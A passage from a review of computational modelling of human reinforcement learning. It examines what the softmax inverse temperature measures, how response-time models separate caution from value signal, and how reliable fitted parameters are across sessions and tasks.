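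Both the random and the systematic parts of the variability grew by about the same proportion when participants had six choices left instead of one. This is a little odd if people explore by increasing randomness in the brain, since that should leave their systematic biases unchanged. A simpler explanation is that reward counts for less in the decision. If the weight on the difference in payoff halves, every other influence on the choice, random or not, becomes twice as large by comparison. Wang and Wilson favour this explanation, and it agrees with the analysis of response times in *The dynamics of explore–exploit decisions reveal a signal-to-noise mechanism for random exploration* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2021).

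The information bonus is measured in points of reward, so halving the weight on reward doubles any bonus the participant already had. Part of the originally reported increase in directed exploration with the horizon could therefore have the same cause as the increase in randomness, a lower weight on reward.

The 86% is an upper limit on true randomness, because "random" in this model means only that the choice did not repeat when the payoffs did. It would include the effects of where participants looked and whether they were scratching their nose, two of Wang and Wilson's examples. It would also include the effects of the previous game's payoffs and of any strategy that ran across games, such as alternating between left and right. All of these could be perfectly predictable to someone who had measured them.

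Repeating a game cannot separate learning noise from choice noise either. A participant's two choices would sometimes differ if they misjudged the average differently each time, or if they judged it correctly and then slipped when choosing. The difference between these errors shows up in later trials, but the analysis stops at the first free choice.

### Lapses and periods of inattention

Some choices may not depend on the values at all. In perceptual experiments, subjects make a fairly constant number of errors, called lapses, even on the easiest trials. *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration* argues that many lapses are exploration. It describes the usual explanation as inattention, where the subject sometimes fails to attend to the stimulus and then guesses.

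In a learning model, the simplest way to allow for lapses is to mix the softmax with random picks:

P(k) = (1 − ε) × softmax(k) + ε/K

where K is the number of options and ε is the fraction of lapses. Leaving lapses out lowers β, and it does so most when the choices are easy. Suppose a subject has β = 5 and lapses on 10% of trials. If two options always differ in value by 0.2, a model without lapses gives a β of 4.4. If they differ by 0.8, it gives 3.3, because the subject should hardly ever get such an easy choice wrong.

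With a constant ε, lapses are equally likely on every trial. But people who get bored or tired are more likely to stop paying attention for a while and then recover. Dynamic noise estimation, a method from Collins's group, allows for this with two hidden states. In the engaged state the subject follows the learning model, and in the random state they pick any option with equal probability. Two more parameters give the probabilities of switching from each state to the other between trials.

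The method uses the subject's choices to estimate the probability that they are engaged. Suppose an engaged subject becomes random with probability 0.05 per trial, and a random one becomes engaged again with probability 0.2. Over a long session, the subject is engaged 80% of the time. Suppose the subject then makes a choice that has a probability of 0.05 under the learning model but 0.5 under random picking. The probability that they are engaged on the next trial falls from 0.80 to 0.41. If they make another such choice, it falls to 0.25. A third such choice then has a probability of 0.39, compared with 0.14 under a constant lapse rate of 20%. The run of odd choices therefore reduces the likelihood much less, and lowers the estimate of β less, than it would under a constant lapse rate.

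When lapses cluster like this, choice noise is no longer independent from trial to trial, so a run of bad choices is no longer clear evidence of learning noise. The pattern of choices within the run can still help distinguish the two. An inattentive subject picks all the options about equally, including ones that have just given poor outcomes, whereas a subject with a distorted value estimate keeps returning to one option, usually after a surprising outcome. A task with only two options and a few hundred trials may not produce enough such runs to tell the difference.

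### Where the accounts conflict

Researchers disagree mainly about what the randomness in a softmax fit usually represents. Many have read it as exploration, but Findling and colleagues attribute most non-greedy choices in their task to imprecise learning. Both can be right about different tasks. In a long bandit task with changing payoffs, the subject has to keep updating values from memory, which leaves a lot of room for error. In the Horizon Task only four payoffs matter, and they stay on the screen.

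The percentages from these studies are not directly comparable. Wang and Wilson's 86% is the share of variance from noise that did not repeat, while Drugowitsch and colleagues' 89% is the share from noise in inference. Findling and colleagues' figure is a share of choices. Shares of variance can also mislead about how much a source matters. If learning noise and choice noise are independent and have standard deviations of 6 and 8 points, the total standard deviation is 10 points, and learning noise makes up 36% of the variance. Removing it would reduce the standard deviation only from 10 to 8.

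Explanations conflict more sharply over why choices become more variable with a longer horizon. If people vary their choices to explore, the increase should disappear when they can see the payoffs of both machines throughout the game, since they then have nothing to gain by trying the other one. The increase should remain if people are less careful when each choice matters less. Findling and colleagues' condition in which people saw both outcomes points towards exploration, but it did not vary the horizon.

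Imprecise learning and exploration may also overlap, because unplanned noise can still be useful. Findling and Wyart (2024), in *Computation noise promotes zero-shot adaptation to uncertainty during decision-making*, trained artificial neural networks on a two-armed bandit in which one arm gave a reward 95% of the time and the other 5%, with no change in which arm was better. They then tested the networks, without further training, on games in which the arms swapped reward rates halfway through. Networks with random noise in their internal activity soon switched to the new better arm. Networks without noise learned the original task equally well but had trouble switching away from the arm they had learned to choose. Removing the noise from a trained network made it slower to switch.

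In another task, the networks learned what single cues predicted and then had to combine several cues. Noise in their internal computations helped them do this, but training them to make more random choices did not. That noise would have appeared as a low β in a softmax fit.

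## What do response times reveal that choices alone do not?

A softmax fit uses only the choices, so it does not distinguish a subject who picks machine A at once from one who hesitates for three seconds before picking it. Most experiments also record response times, which help explain why a subject chose wrongly. Someone may choose the worse machine because they barely know which is better, or because they know quite well but answered in a hurry, and either would lower the fitted β.

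### Evidence, drift and boundaries

In the drift-diffusion model, a subject choosing between two options gathers noisy evidence over time about which is better. Each new piece of evidence moves a running total towards the boundary for one option or the other, and the subject responds when the total reaches either boundary. Because the evidence is noisy, the total sometimes reaches the boundary for the worse option first.

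The drift rate, v, is the average speed at which the total moves towards the better option. The boundary separation, a, is the distance between the two boundaries, which sets how much evidence the subject requires. Non-decision time covers everything else, such as seeing the options and pressing the button. A higher drift rate makes responses faster and more accurate, but wider boundaries make them slower and more accurate. Non-decision time adds a constant delay and doesn't affect accuracy. Researchers can estimate all three because their effects differ.

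In a learning task, the drift rate has to depend on what the subject has learned. The simplest combined model updates the option values with the delta rule and sets the drift rate to v = mΔQ, where ΔQ is Q_A − Q_B. The weight m determines how much drift a given difference in value produces.

### Two routes to the same β

Suppose the evidence starts midway between the boundaries and its noise has a variance of 1 per second. Let x be the distance of the running total from its starting point, so that the boundaries lie at a/2 and −a/2. The average of exp(−2vx) stays at 1 throughout the decision, because the drift lowers it exactly as fast as the noise raises it. At the end, x is a/2 with probability P and −a/2 with probability 1 − P, so

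P·exp(−av) + (1 − P)·exp(av) = 1

Solving this for P gives

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−av))

Setting the drift rate v to mΔQ gives the two-option softmax rule with β = a·m. A fitted β therefore mixes the subject's caution (a) with the strength of the value signal (m). In *Simultaneous Hierarchical Bayesian Parameter Estimation for Reinforcement Learning and Drift Diffusion Models*, Pedersen and Frank (2020) describe softmax as equivalent to a diffusion model that ignores response times.

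The mean decision time follows from the same quantities. The total moves by v per second on average, so the mean time is the average end point divided by v:

mean decision time = (a/2v)·tanh(av/2)

The function tanh is S-shaped and runs from −1 to 1. The table applies both formulas to a value difference of 0.5.

| a | m | β | Choice of the better option | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
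| 1.5 | 2 | 3 | 82% | 0.48 s |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 82% | 1.91 s |
| 1.5 | 4 | 6 | 95% | 0.34 s |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 95% | 1.36 s |

The first two subjects make the same choices, but the second takes four times as long to decide. The last two rows show two ways to double the first subject's β. A stronger value signal speeds up the decisions, and wider boundaries slow them down. A drug that doubled β could have either effect, and a softmax fit would be the same in both cases.

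Response times still cannot separate the strength of the signal from the amount of noise, both of which affect β. Doubling the drift, the boundaries and the standard deviation of the noise leaves every choice and response time unchanged, so researchers usually fix that standard deviation at 1. The weight m then measures the signal relative to the noise.

Caution can change easily, as an experiment by Miletić and colleagues in *A new model of decision processing in instrumental learning tasks* shows. Before each choice, a cue told 19 participants to be fast or to be accurate, and on fast trials they had to respond within 0.6 seconds to earn points. In the best-fitting diffusion model, the value signal was the same in both conditions, but the average boundary parameter was 1.11 on fast trials and 1.42 on accurate ones. That is a 22% drop in β, even though the two kinds of trial were randomly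 mixed and participants knew just as much about the options in both.

### Combining learning with diffusion

In *A reinforcement learning diffusion decision model for value-based decisions* (2019), Fontanesi, Gluth and colleagues compared several combined models on data from 27 people, who each made 240 choices. In each block, participants learned about four options that gave 36, 40, 50 and 54 points on average. They chose between two at a time and then saw the rewards for both. The average rewards differed by 14 points in the easy pairs and 4 in the hard ones.

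Participants chose the better option 89% of the time in easy pairs and 74% in hard ones, and were slightly faster in the easy pairs. The overall value of a pair affected only their speed. They were right 81% of the time in both the more valuable and the less valuable pairs, but took 1.35 seconds over the more valuable pairs and 1.48 over the less valuable ones. Softmax correctly predicts the equal accuracy, but the choices alone don't reveal the difference in speed.

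The table compares some of the models by WAIC, which, like BIC, is lower for better models. All the combined models in the table have separate learning rates for positive and negative prediction errors.

| Model | Drift rate | Boundary separation | WAIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion without learning | One for easy pairs, one for hard | One for each pair | 10,433 |
| Combined | Proportional to ΔQ | Fixed | 10,369 |
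| Combined, from earlier work by Pedersen's group | Proportional to ΔQ | Changes over the block | 10,322 |
| Combined | Proportional to ΔQ | Depends on the pair's average value | 10,048 |
| Combined | S-shaped function of ΔQ | Fixed | 10,039 |
| Combined | S-shaped function of ΔQ | Depends on the pair's average value | 9,607 |

Adding learning alone to the diffusion model improved the score only a little. The larger improvements came from narrowing the boundaries for valuable pairs, which explains the faster responses, and from letting the drift rate level off as the value difference grows.

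The second change matters for softmax too, because β = a·m holds only if drift is proportional to the value difference. Taken at face value, the accuracies above imply a β of 0.26 per point in the hard pairs and 0.15 in the easy ones. Mistakes made early in learning and differences between participants probably explain part of that gap. If the rest is real, a single β understates how well people tell similar options apart and overstates how reliably they avoid a much worse one.

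### Racing accumulators

The plain diffusion model also overestimates the spread of response times. In Miletić and colleagues' first experiment, 55 people each made 208 choices between pairs of symbols. The model reproduced the rise in accuracy and came fairly close to the median response times, but it predicted far too much variation and too many very slow responses. Letting the starting point, drift rate and non-decision time vary from trial to trial fixed much of this, but non-decision time then had to range from about 0.27 to 0.64 seconds, which the researchers considered implausible.

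They proposed a race instead. Each option has its own accumulator, and the first to reach a threshold determines the choice. The drift rate of A's accumulator is

v_A = V0 + w_d(Q_A − Q_B) + w_s(Q_A + Q_B)

where V0 is an urgency term that pushes both accumulators forward whatever the evidence. B's accumulator has the same equation with the difference reversed. In the first experiment, the average estimates were 2.46 for V0, 2.25 for w_d and 0.36 for w_s. The race model scored 4,577 on a criterion similar to WAIC, compared with 7,673 for plain diffusion and 4,844 for diffusion with the extra variability.

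In the race model, responses to valuable pairs are faster because a higher sum of values speeds up both accumulators, so the thresholds need not change. Miletić and colleagues argue that this is more plausible than Fontanesi and colleagues' account, in which people must adjust their caution as soon as they see the options. But Miletić and colleagues did not fit a diffusion model with value-dependent boundaries, so their scores cannot be used to choose between the two explanations.

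The race model also changes how β should be interpreted. Its choice probabilities do not follow the softmax formula exactly, and greater urgency ends the race sooner, leaving less time for the value difference to affect the choice. When the researchers fitted the race model to the experiment with speed cues, the best version had both a lower threshold and greater urgency on fast trials, and both changes would appear as noise in a softmax fit.

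In a reversal task with 47 participants, choices settled about 20 trials after the better option switched, but responses stayed slower than before the switch for up to about 40 trials. In the race model, this happens because the previously preferred option keeps some of its value, so the difference between the options stays smaller than it was before the switch.

Miletić and colleagues also fitted an ordinary softmax model to this experiment. Its overall score can't be compared with those of the diffusion and race models because it predicts only choices, but it reproduced the choices about as well as they did. All three models adapted too slowly after the reversal because their learning rule was too slow, which a better model of the decision could not correct.

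### Do response times improve the estimates?

Response times can help separate the learning rate from β because they keep changing after choices have become almost perfect. The two learners compared earlier have α = 0.1 with β = 10 and α = 0.2 with β = 5. After ten wins on A, with B's value still at zero, their rates of choosing A differ by only one percentage point, which would take hundreds of trials to detect. If both have a boundary separation of 1.5, their mean decision times are 0.17 and 0.25 seconds, a difference that is much easier to detect.

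Ballard and McClure (2019), in *Joint modeling of reaction times and choice improves parameter identifiability*, found that adding response times substantially improved estimates of the learning rate in both simulated and real data. They also calculated that, because of errors in fitting, a researcher needs about 136 subjects to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3 between the learning rate and some other measure. This is 60% more than the 85 suggested by a standard calculation, and roughly what one would expect if fitted and true learning rates correlated at 0.79.

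In the simulations, combining response times with priors gave the best estimates. In the real data, priors reduced the benefit of response times, possibly because the priors were wrong.

Shahar, Hauser and colleagues (2019), in *Improving the reliability of model-based decision-making estimates in the two-stage decision task*, found a similar benefit for a different parameter. In their task, a first choice usually leads to one pair of options but sometimes to another. The parameter measures how far people plan using these odds rather than just repeating first choices that led to reward. They had data from 554 people aged 14 to 24, tested twice about a year and a half apart. Estimates based on choices alone had poor parameter recovery and poor stability. Adding response times substantially improved both, as did using more trials. This is good evidence for using response times in such tasks,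 but it does not show that β becomes more stable.

### What changes when people explore

Feng and colleagues used response times to ask why choices in the Horizon Task become more variable when people have six choices left instead of one. Since β = a·m, people could have lowered the boundaries (a), the value signal (m) or both. Lower boundaries would mean deciding on less evidence, as someone might if a mistake mattered less.

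The two explanations predict different changes in speed. When two machines look equally good, the mean decision time is a²/4, which depends only on the boundaries. When one looks much better, the time is close to a/(2v), so a weaker value signal makes people slower. In the data, the average payoffs had a weaker effect on response times when six choices remained. Responses were also slower at most payoff differences, which points to a weaker signal.

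The researchers then fitted a diffusion model to the first free choices of 46 people, letting every parameter change with the number of choices left. When more choices were left, the effect of the payoff difference on drift fell to about 65% of its one-choice level, and the boundary separation fell to about 93%. These changes would make decisions between equally good machines take about 13% less time, and decisions between very unequal ones up to 45% more. People seem to become a little less cautious when they have more choices left, but most of the extra variability in this model comes from the weaker effect of the payoff difference.

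The two changes account for only part of the extra variability. Together they would reduce β to about 60% of its one-choice level, whereas softmax fits to the same choices put it at 43% to 46%. Some of the gap may come from where the evidence started. It started closer to the boundary for the machine with the higher average, and this bias shrank when six choices remained, which would also make choices depend less on the payoffs. The gap may also arise partly because ratios averaged across people need not multiply exactly.

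These results suggest that haste is unlikely to be the main cause of the extra variability, but they do not show that the variability is deliberate. Someone who paid less attention to the payoffs because a single mistake mattered less would also have a lower drift rate. Response times also cannot show whether the value signal weakened or the noise increased, although the results from Wang and Wilson's repeated games suggest a weaker signal.

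### Limits of the method

The analysis assumes that each response time measures a single uninterrupted decision. If a participant looks away to read a message, the delay lowers the estimated drift rate or widens the estimated boundaries. Fontanesi and colleagues discarded responses slower than 3 seconds for this kind of reason, but a cutoff can also remove genuine slow decisions.

Very fast responses cause a different problem, because the estimated non-decision time can't be longer than the quickest response. One accidental key press can therefore force the estimate down for the whole session. *Dopamine regulates decision thresholds in human reinforcement learning in males* and *Decomposition of Reinforcement Learning Deficits in Disordered Gambling via Drift Diffusion Modeling* both discard each participant's fastest 5% of trials before fitting.

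It may also be unclear when the decision began. In the Horizon Task, participants see four payoffs before their first free choice, so they can start comparing the machines early. Feng and colleagues suggest this may be why the payoffs affected the starting point.

Models of response times also need more parameters and more data. The combined model in *Sex-biased computations underlying differential set shift performance in mice* has seven kinds of parameter, compared with two in the basic softmax learning model. Feng and colleagues estimated 20 parameters per person and excluded anyone with fewer than 131 usable games for either horizon, which helped reduce their sample from 60 people to 46. They expected studies of patients and older people to need simpler versions, because these groups often can't complete so many trials.

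The standard diffusion model also handles only two options, so it cannot be fitted to four-armed bandits such as Daw and colleagues' task. Miletić and colleagues' race model can handle more by giving each option one accumulator for every rival. Three options require six accumulators, and four would require twelve. With three options, an option wins when both of its accumulators have reached the threshold. The model reproduced accuracy and response times for 34 people choosing among three options, with no more parameters than for two.

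## Does a person's fitted temperature stay the same from one session to the next?

Researchers who link a low β to a symptom or a personality trait usually assume that β is a lasting property of the person. If it is, someone who repeats a task a few weeks later should get roughly the same estimate. In ordinary learning tasks, agreement between the two estimates is typically moderate with hierarchical fitting and can be close to zero when each person's choices are fitted separately. β also tends to rise with practice.

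### The intraclass correlation

The usual measure of stability is the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the total variance that comes from lasting differences between people:

ICC = variance between people / (variance between people + variance within people)

The variance within people includes real change and measurement error. Suppose β has a standard deviation of 2 across people, and each person's estimates vary from session to session with a standard deviation of 2. The ICC is then 4 / (4 + 4) = 0.5. If the standard deviation between sessions were only 1, the ICC would be 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8.

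An ICC can be low because people change, because the measurement is imprecise, or because the people tested hardly differ from one another (Waltmann, Schlagenhauf and Deserno, 2022, *Sufficient reliability of the behavioral and computational readouts*). In the first example, a more varied group with a standard deviation of 4 would have an ICC of 0.8, although each person's estimates would be no steadier between sessions.

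Some versions of the ICC count a shift shared by everyone as disagreement, and others ignore it. If everyone's β rose by exactly 3, the ICC would be 1 in the versions that ignore the shift and lower in the others. Papers also differ in how they label the same ICC. A value of 0.6 is "good" on the scale that Waltmann and colleagues use but "moderate" on another common scale.

### How low reliability hides correlations

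Random error in β weakens its correlation with anything else. This is called attenuation, and the standard formula is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of β × reliability of the other measure)

If the true correlation between β and a symptom is 0.4, and the reliabilities of β and the symptom questionnaire are 0.5 and 0.8, the observed correlation is about 0.4 × √(0.5 × 0.8), or 0.25. A researcher needs over 120 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.25, compared with about 47 for a correlation of 0.4.

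The formula matters most for lasting traits. A person's β and mood can both change from day to day and still be closely related on any one day. An unreliable β can also be used to compare groups, because individual errors average out in large groups, but the comparison requires more people than it would with a reliable measure.

### Five weeks apart

In *Test–retest reliability of reinforcement learning parameters* (2023), Schaaf, Weidinger and colleagues tested people online twice, five weeks apart. After exclusions, 69 people had completed a bandit task in both sessions and another 47 had completed a reversal task. The bandit task had 160 trials, in which people learned which of two pictures was more likely to win a dollar or avoid losing one. The reversal task had 250 trials with a single pair of shapes.

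The researchers fitted several models in several ways. The table shows the ICCs for a softmax model with separate learning rates for gains and losses. The last column comes from 100 simulated people whose parameters were identical in both sessions, so only randomness in the task and choices, and the fitting errors it caused, could lower their ICCs.

| Task and parameter | Real people, maximum likelihood | Real people, hierarchical fitting | Simulated people, hierarchical fitting |
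|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit, β | 0.08 | 0.42 | 0.81 |
| Bandit, learning rate for gains | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.62 |
| Bandit, learning rate for losses | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.86 |
| Reversal, β | about 0.01 | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| Reversal, learning rate for gains | 0.10 | about 0.01 | 0.58 |
| Reversal, learning rate for losses | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.83 |

With maximum likelihood, a person's β in the first session barely predicted their β in the second. Hierarchical fitting made β much more stable. On the reversal task, it became about as stable as scores on a ten-question reasoning test (ICC 0.60) and a much simpler measure, the proportion of wins after which a person repeated their choice (0.62). Under hierarchical fitting, the learning rate for gains was less stable than β, partly because it was hard to estimate even for simulated people.

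Simulated people had much higher ICCs than real ones, which Schaaf and colleagues take as evidence that real people's learning parameters changed. The attenuation formula gives a rough estimate of the change. If fitting error alone would lower the ICC of β to 0.81 on the bandit task, an observed ICC of 0.42 implies that people's true values correlated at about 0.42 / 0.81 = 0.52 between sessions. The same calculation gives 0.68 for the reversal task.

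But the maximum-likelihood results conflict with this reasoning. A real change in the person should not depend on how the researcher fits the data. Simulated people had an ICC of 0.76 for β on the reversal task with maximum likelihood, so real people should have had one of about 0.68 × 0.76 = 0.52, but theirs was about 0.01. Fitting errors therefore seem to be larger for real people than for simulated ones, probably because real people don't follow the model exactly. This extra error may explain some of the gap that looks like change.

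### Different tasks, different weak points

*Reliability of Decision-Making and Reinforcement Learning Computational Parameters* (Mkrtchian, Valton and Roiser, 2023) reports tests of 50 healthy people who did a four-option restless bandit task twice, two weeks apart. Each choice could bring a reward, a punishment, both or neither. The model had separate learning rates and sensitivities for rewards and punishments, plus a lapse rate. The sensitivities multiply the outcomes and take the place of β.

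In the 47 people whose data could be fitted, the ICC was 0.52 for reward sensitivity and 0.45 for punishment sensitivity. The learning rates were somewhat more reliable, at 0.60 and 0.63, whereas in Schaaf and colleagues' data they were mostly less reliable than β. One likely reason is that payoffs drift throughout a restless task, so every part of the session contains information about how fast a person learns.

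The lapse rate had an ICC of 0.01. Researchers sometimes add a lapse rate to keep inattention from lowering β. This may work for the group, but they can't use these estimates to tell which individuals are inattentive.

Mkrtchian and colleagues also tested stability by using each person's parameters from the first session to predict that person's choices in the second. These predictions were better than those made with other people's parameters, so the parameters captured differences between people that lasted for two weeks.

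A parameter can also be much less reliable than others from the same task. In *Approach-avoidance reinforcement learning as a translational and computational model of anxiety-related avoidance*, Yamamori, Robinson and Roiser (2023) retested 57 people on a restless task with two options, one of which sometimes produced an unpleasant sound as well as a reward. Most measures had reliabilities between 0.40 and 0.77, but the reliability of the learning rate for punishments was −0.45. Participants set the volume themselves, so the punishment may not have been equally unpleasant in both sessions.

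### Fitting both sessions together

Researchers can improve these figures by fitting both sessions in one model. Each person still has separate parameters for each session, but the model also estimates how strongly the two sessions' parameters correlate across people. If that correlation is high, a person's choices in the second session help estimate their β in the first.

Waltmann and colleagues tested this with a 160-trial reversal task that 40 people completed twice, a week apart, and analysed data from 38 of them. Maximum likelihood generally gave very unreliable parameters. Using priors based on the whole group made the parameters much more reliable, and fitting both sessions together improved reliability further. Even simple behavioural measures became more reliable. For example, the ICC for repeating a wrong choice after two losses in a row rose from 0.25 with separate fits to 0.72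 with a joint fit.

A joint model could inflate reliability by pulling the estimates from the two sessions together. Waltmann and colleagues checked this with 500 simulated datasets of simple yes-or-no choices with known true reliability. Separate fits clearly underestimated the reliability, and correlating the estimates from a joint fit moderately overestimated it. Calculating reliability from the variances in the joint model was most accurate, because these allow for the uncertainty in each person's estimate.

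The joint model estimates how stable people's underlying parameters are without fitting error, which the ordinary ICC includes. In Mkrtchian and colleagues' data, the joint model gave 0.68 for reward sensitivity, compared with 0.52 for separate fits. Estimates from a single session still contain fitting error, so the lower figure is the better guide to how much their correlation with symptoms will shrink.

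Joint fitting helped much less when Schaaf and colleagues tried it on their own data, using a more complex model in which people also learn about the option they did not choose. The ICC of β rose from 0.53 to 0.59 on the reversal task but fell from 0.47 to 0.43 on the bandit task, where the ICC of the learning rate for losses also dropped from 0.26 to 0.03. In simulated people with fixed parameters, the same method gave correlations above 0.98. Joint fitting can therefore work very well when the model is right, but it does not reliably make real people's parameter estimates more stable.

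Small samples explain some of the disagreement. A rough 95% interval around Schaaf and colleagues' ICC for β runs from 0.20 to 0.60 on the bandit task and from 0.39 to 0.76 on the reversal task, so β may be equally reliable on both. Williams, FitzGibbon and colleagues (2025), in *Sample size matters when estimating test–retest reliability of behaviour*, repeated Waltmann and colleagues' analysis on 150 people with a similar reversal task and found a similar pattern of reliability. In their simulations, estimating the share of variance due to differences between people to within 0.05, with 80% confidence, required a median of 68 people for model parameters and 167 for behavioural measures.

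### Practice

People usually get better at a task when they repeat it, and this can change β dramatically. Zorowitz, Karni and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Reliability of the Pavlovian Go/No-Go Task for Computational Psychiatry Research*, had 103 people play a game in which they decided whether to repair robots by pressing a key. The types of robot differed in whether they needed a key press and in whether they won or lost points. A correct response brought the better of two outcomes 80% of the time. People played on the first day and again 3, 14 and 28 days later.

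The model had separate βs for rewards and punishments, which the researchers call sensitivities. Both rose almost threefold between the first session and the second, then levelled off. The learning rate for rewards fell at the same time, so the trade-off between α and β may have exaggerated the rise, but behaviour did change, with accuracy rising from 85% in the first session to near the maximum in the later ones.

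Zorowitz and colleagues suspect that participants had worked out the structure of the game. Each block had four robots, one of each type, so for every robot that needed a key press there was a matching one that did not. Participants who knew this could identify some robots by elimination, and several said they had done something like this. The model did not include this strategy, so it could fit the more consistent choices only with a higher β.

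Despite this rise, people's rank order changed little. The average rank correlation between sessions was 0.90 for reward sensitivity and 0.97 for punishment sensitivity. If three people have β values of 4, 6 and 8 in one session and 12, 18 and 24 in the next, their ranking is the same although every value has tripled. A practice effect like this does little harm to a study that correlates β with a trait. It is a serious problem for a study that tests patients before and after treatment without a control group, because the treatment would seem to have tripled β.

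The researchers then redesigned the task for a new group of 110 people, who saw 24 robots for 8 to 12 trials each instead of 8 robots for 30 trials each. The robots still came in small batches, but a batch no longer had to include all four types, so elimination no longer worked. Accuracy was 21 percentage points lower on average, and people improved much less between sessions. Both sensitivities still rose, but by less than in the original task.

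The redesign helped the less stable parameters most. The rank correlation rose from 0.40 to 0.85 for the learning rate for rewards, and from 0.40 to 0.71 for the tendency to press the key whenever points were on offer. It rose from 0.90 to 0.98 for reward sensitivity but fell from 0.97 to 0.95 for punishment sensitivity. These figures come from models that share information between a person's sessions, so they may be somewhat too high for the reason Waltmann and colleagues found. They also don't reflect any shift shared by the whole group.

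### Twelve weeks of testing

Two sessions can show that β changed, but not whether it was drifting, improving with practice or just fluctuating. In *Dynamic computational phenotyping of human cognition*, Schurr, Reznik and colleagues (2024) followed 90 people who did seven short tasks every week for 12 weeks and answered questions about their mood and habits.

One task was the bandit with "safe" and "risky" machines from Gershman's group. The weight on the value difference, which is that model's closest equivalent to β, had an ICC of 0.49, lower than the weights on relative uncertainty (0.61) and total uncertainty (0.62). In a task where people chose between a small sum now and a larger one later, β had an ICC of 0.91.

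In the second task the amounts and delays were on the screen, so people did not have to learn anything and β could not trade off with a learning rate. This may be why β was so much steadier. But the fitting method probably also made β look steadier than it was. It pulled each person's weekly estimates towards that person's own average, most strongly when a week's data were sparse, and this task had only 27 choices a week. When Schurr and colleagues pulled every estimate towards the group average instead, the ICCs of all the parameters fell, most of them to below 0.5.

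The team also modelled the changes over time as a combination of practice, mood and unexplained noise. Practice accounted for about 43% of the variation, measured in standard deviations, in the value weight from the bandit task, and this weight rose gradually over the weeks. The uncertainty weights jumped between the first and second sessions and then fluctuated. A single warm-up session might therefore be enough for some parameters but not for the value weight, which is the parameter most like β.

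Mood had smaller and less consistent effects. People in a better mood chose more randomly between getting money sooner and getting it later, but had fewer lapses in a version of the go/no-go task. The analysis found no clear effect of mood on the value weight in the bandit task.

### Too few trials, practice or real change?

If too few trials are the main problem, longer sessions should fix it. In Schaaf and colleagues' bandit task, β had an ICC of 0.42. If fitting error accounts for the whole shortfall from 1, doubling the number of trials would roughly halve the error variance and raise the ICC to 0.59. If their simulations are right about the size of the error, doubling the trials would raise the ICC only to about 0.46, because most of the shortfall would come from people changing between sessions. Fatigue and boredom might cancel out even that gain.

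Comparing two halves of one session also helps separate error from change, since the person has less time to change. In Yamamori and colleagues' full samples, the parameters from the two halves correlated at 0.61 to 0.85, mostly higher than the correlations between sessions. Waltmann and colleagues found a larger gap between within-session and between-session reliability for plain accuracy. Accuracy on odd- and even-numbered trials in the second session correlated at 0.84, but the ICC for accuracy from one week to the next was only 0.41.

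These gaps suggest that something changes between sessions, and the result for accuracy doesn't depend on a learning model. But the true gaps are probably smaller than they look, because neighbouring trials follow much the same recent outcomes. Someone misled by a few unlucky outcomes will probably choose wrongly on both the next odd trial and the next even one, which raises the agreement between odd and even trials within a session.

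Why a person's fitted temperature changes is less clear. Practice is the best-documented cause, but it can change how people rank only if some improve more than others, for instance because they discover a trick that others miss. The evidence for mood is weaker. Schaaf and colleagues found that stressed people learned faster from losses on the bandit task and happier people learned more slowly, but they found no such effect on the reversal task and did not report testing whether mood was related to β.

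People may also change their strategy between sessions. Schaaf and colleagues suggest that some participants stop learning partway through a bandit task and stick with one option. If someone does this in only one of the two sessions, fitting the same model to both will give different values of α and β, even if the person is equally careful and equally interested in the reward each time.

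## Does a temperature fitted in one task predict behaviour in another?

A person's β could be stable from week to week and still describe them only in the task it was fitted to. When researchers gave the same people several tasks, the fitted values did not carry over from one task to another, but people's ranking partly did. Correlations between tasks ranged from slightly negative to about 0.5, depending on the tasks and the models. The overlap between the estimates looks more like general ability or effort than a specific tendency to choose at random.

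Researchers who speak of a person's β may mean that its value is the same in every task, so that someone with a β of 4 in a bandit task also has a β of 4 in a reversal task. They may mean only that people rank in the same order across tasks, or they may mean that β measures the same mental process in each task. A consistent ranking does not show that the process is the same. Someone might rank as noisy in a long, dull task because their attention wanders, and in a short, changing one because they explore.

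### Three tasks in one visit

In *The interpretation of computational model parameters depends on the context*, Eckstein, Master and colleagues (2022) gave three learning tasks to 291 people aged 8 to 30 in a single visit. The comparison covers the 247 who performed well enough in all three. In the butterfly task, people learned which of two flowers each of four butterflies preferred. A correct guess won a point 70% of the time, and a wrong guess did 30% of the time. In the reversal task, one of two boxes held a coin 75% of the time and the other never did, and the boxes swapped roles without warning. In the picture task, people learned which of three keys went with each picture, and the feedback was always accurate.

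Every reward was 0 or 1, so differences in reward units cannot explain differences in β. The mean of 1/β was 0.33 in the reversal task (β of about 3) and 0.095 in the butterfly task (β of about 10.5). This gap of 0.235 was larger than the standard deviation of 1/β between people in either task, which was 0.15 in the reversal task and 0.009 in the butterfly task. The model for the picture task measured noise as a rate of random picks, ε, which has no direct equivalent in β.

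Eckstein and colleagues suggest that people adapted to the tasks, since frequent reversals call for more exploration. But the lower β in the reversal task does not mean that people followed their rewards less closely there, because their learning rates also differed. The average learning rate after a win was 0.77 in the reversal task and 0.22 in the butterfly task. The reversal model also lowers the value of the other box after a win.

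Suppose both options start at 0.5 and the first choice wins. The values then differ by 0.77 in the reversal task and by 0.11 in the butterfly task. With the average parameters, and without the reversal model's habit term, a person should repeat the winning choice more often in the reversal task (91% of the time) than in the butterfly task (76%), even though β is lower in the reversal task.

People's noise rankings carried over between tasks better than their noise values did. The table shows how well noise in one task predicted noise in another after controlling for age. This control matters because younger participants were noisier in all three tasks. A coefficient of 0.28 means that someone whose noise is one standard deviation above average for their age in one task should be about 0.28 standard deviations above average in the other.

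| Tasks compared | Coefficient | Clearly below the simulated ceiling? |
|---|---|---|
| Butterfly and reversal | 0.28 | Yes |
| Butterfly and picture | 0.19 | No |
| Reversal and picture | 0.04 | Yes |

The ceiling in the last column is the most agreement the method could have detected. To estimate it, Eckstein and colleagues simulated people who used the same parameters in all three tasks, fitted the same models to their choices and correlated the fitted parameters across tasks. In these simulated people, every parameter predicted its counterpart in the other tasks. Schaaf and colleagues used the same approach for repeated sessions.

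The coefficient for the butterfly and picture tasks was only 0.19, but it reached the ceiling. This is weak evidence for a shared trait, because the ceiling for this pair may have been low or imprecise. For the other two pairs, people probably changed less between tasks than the shortfall suggests, because real people do not follow the models exactly.

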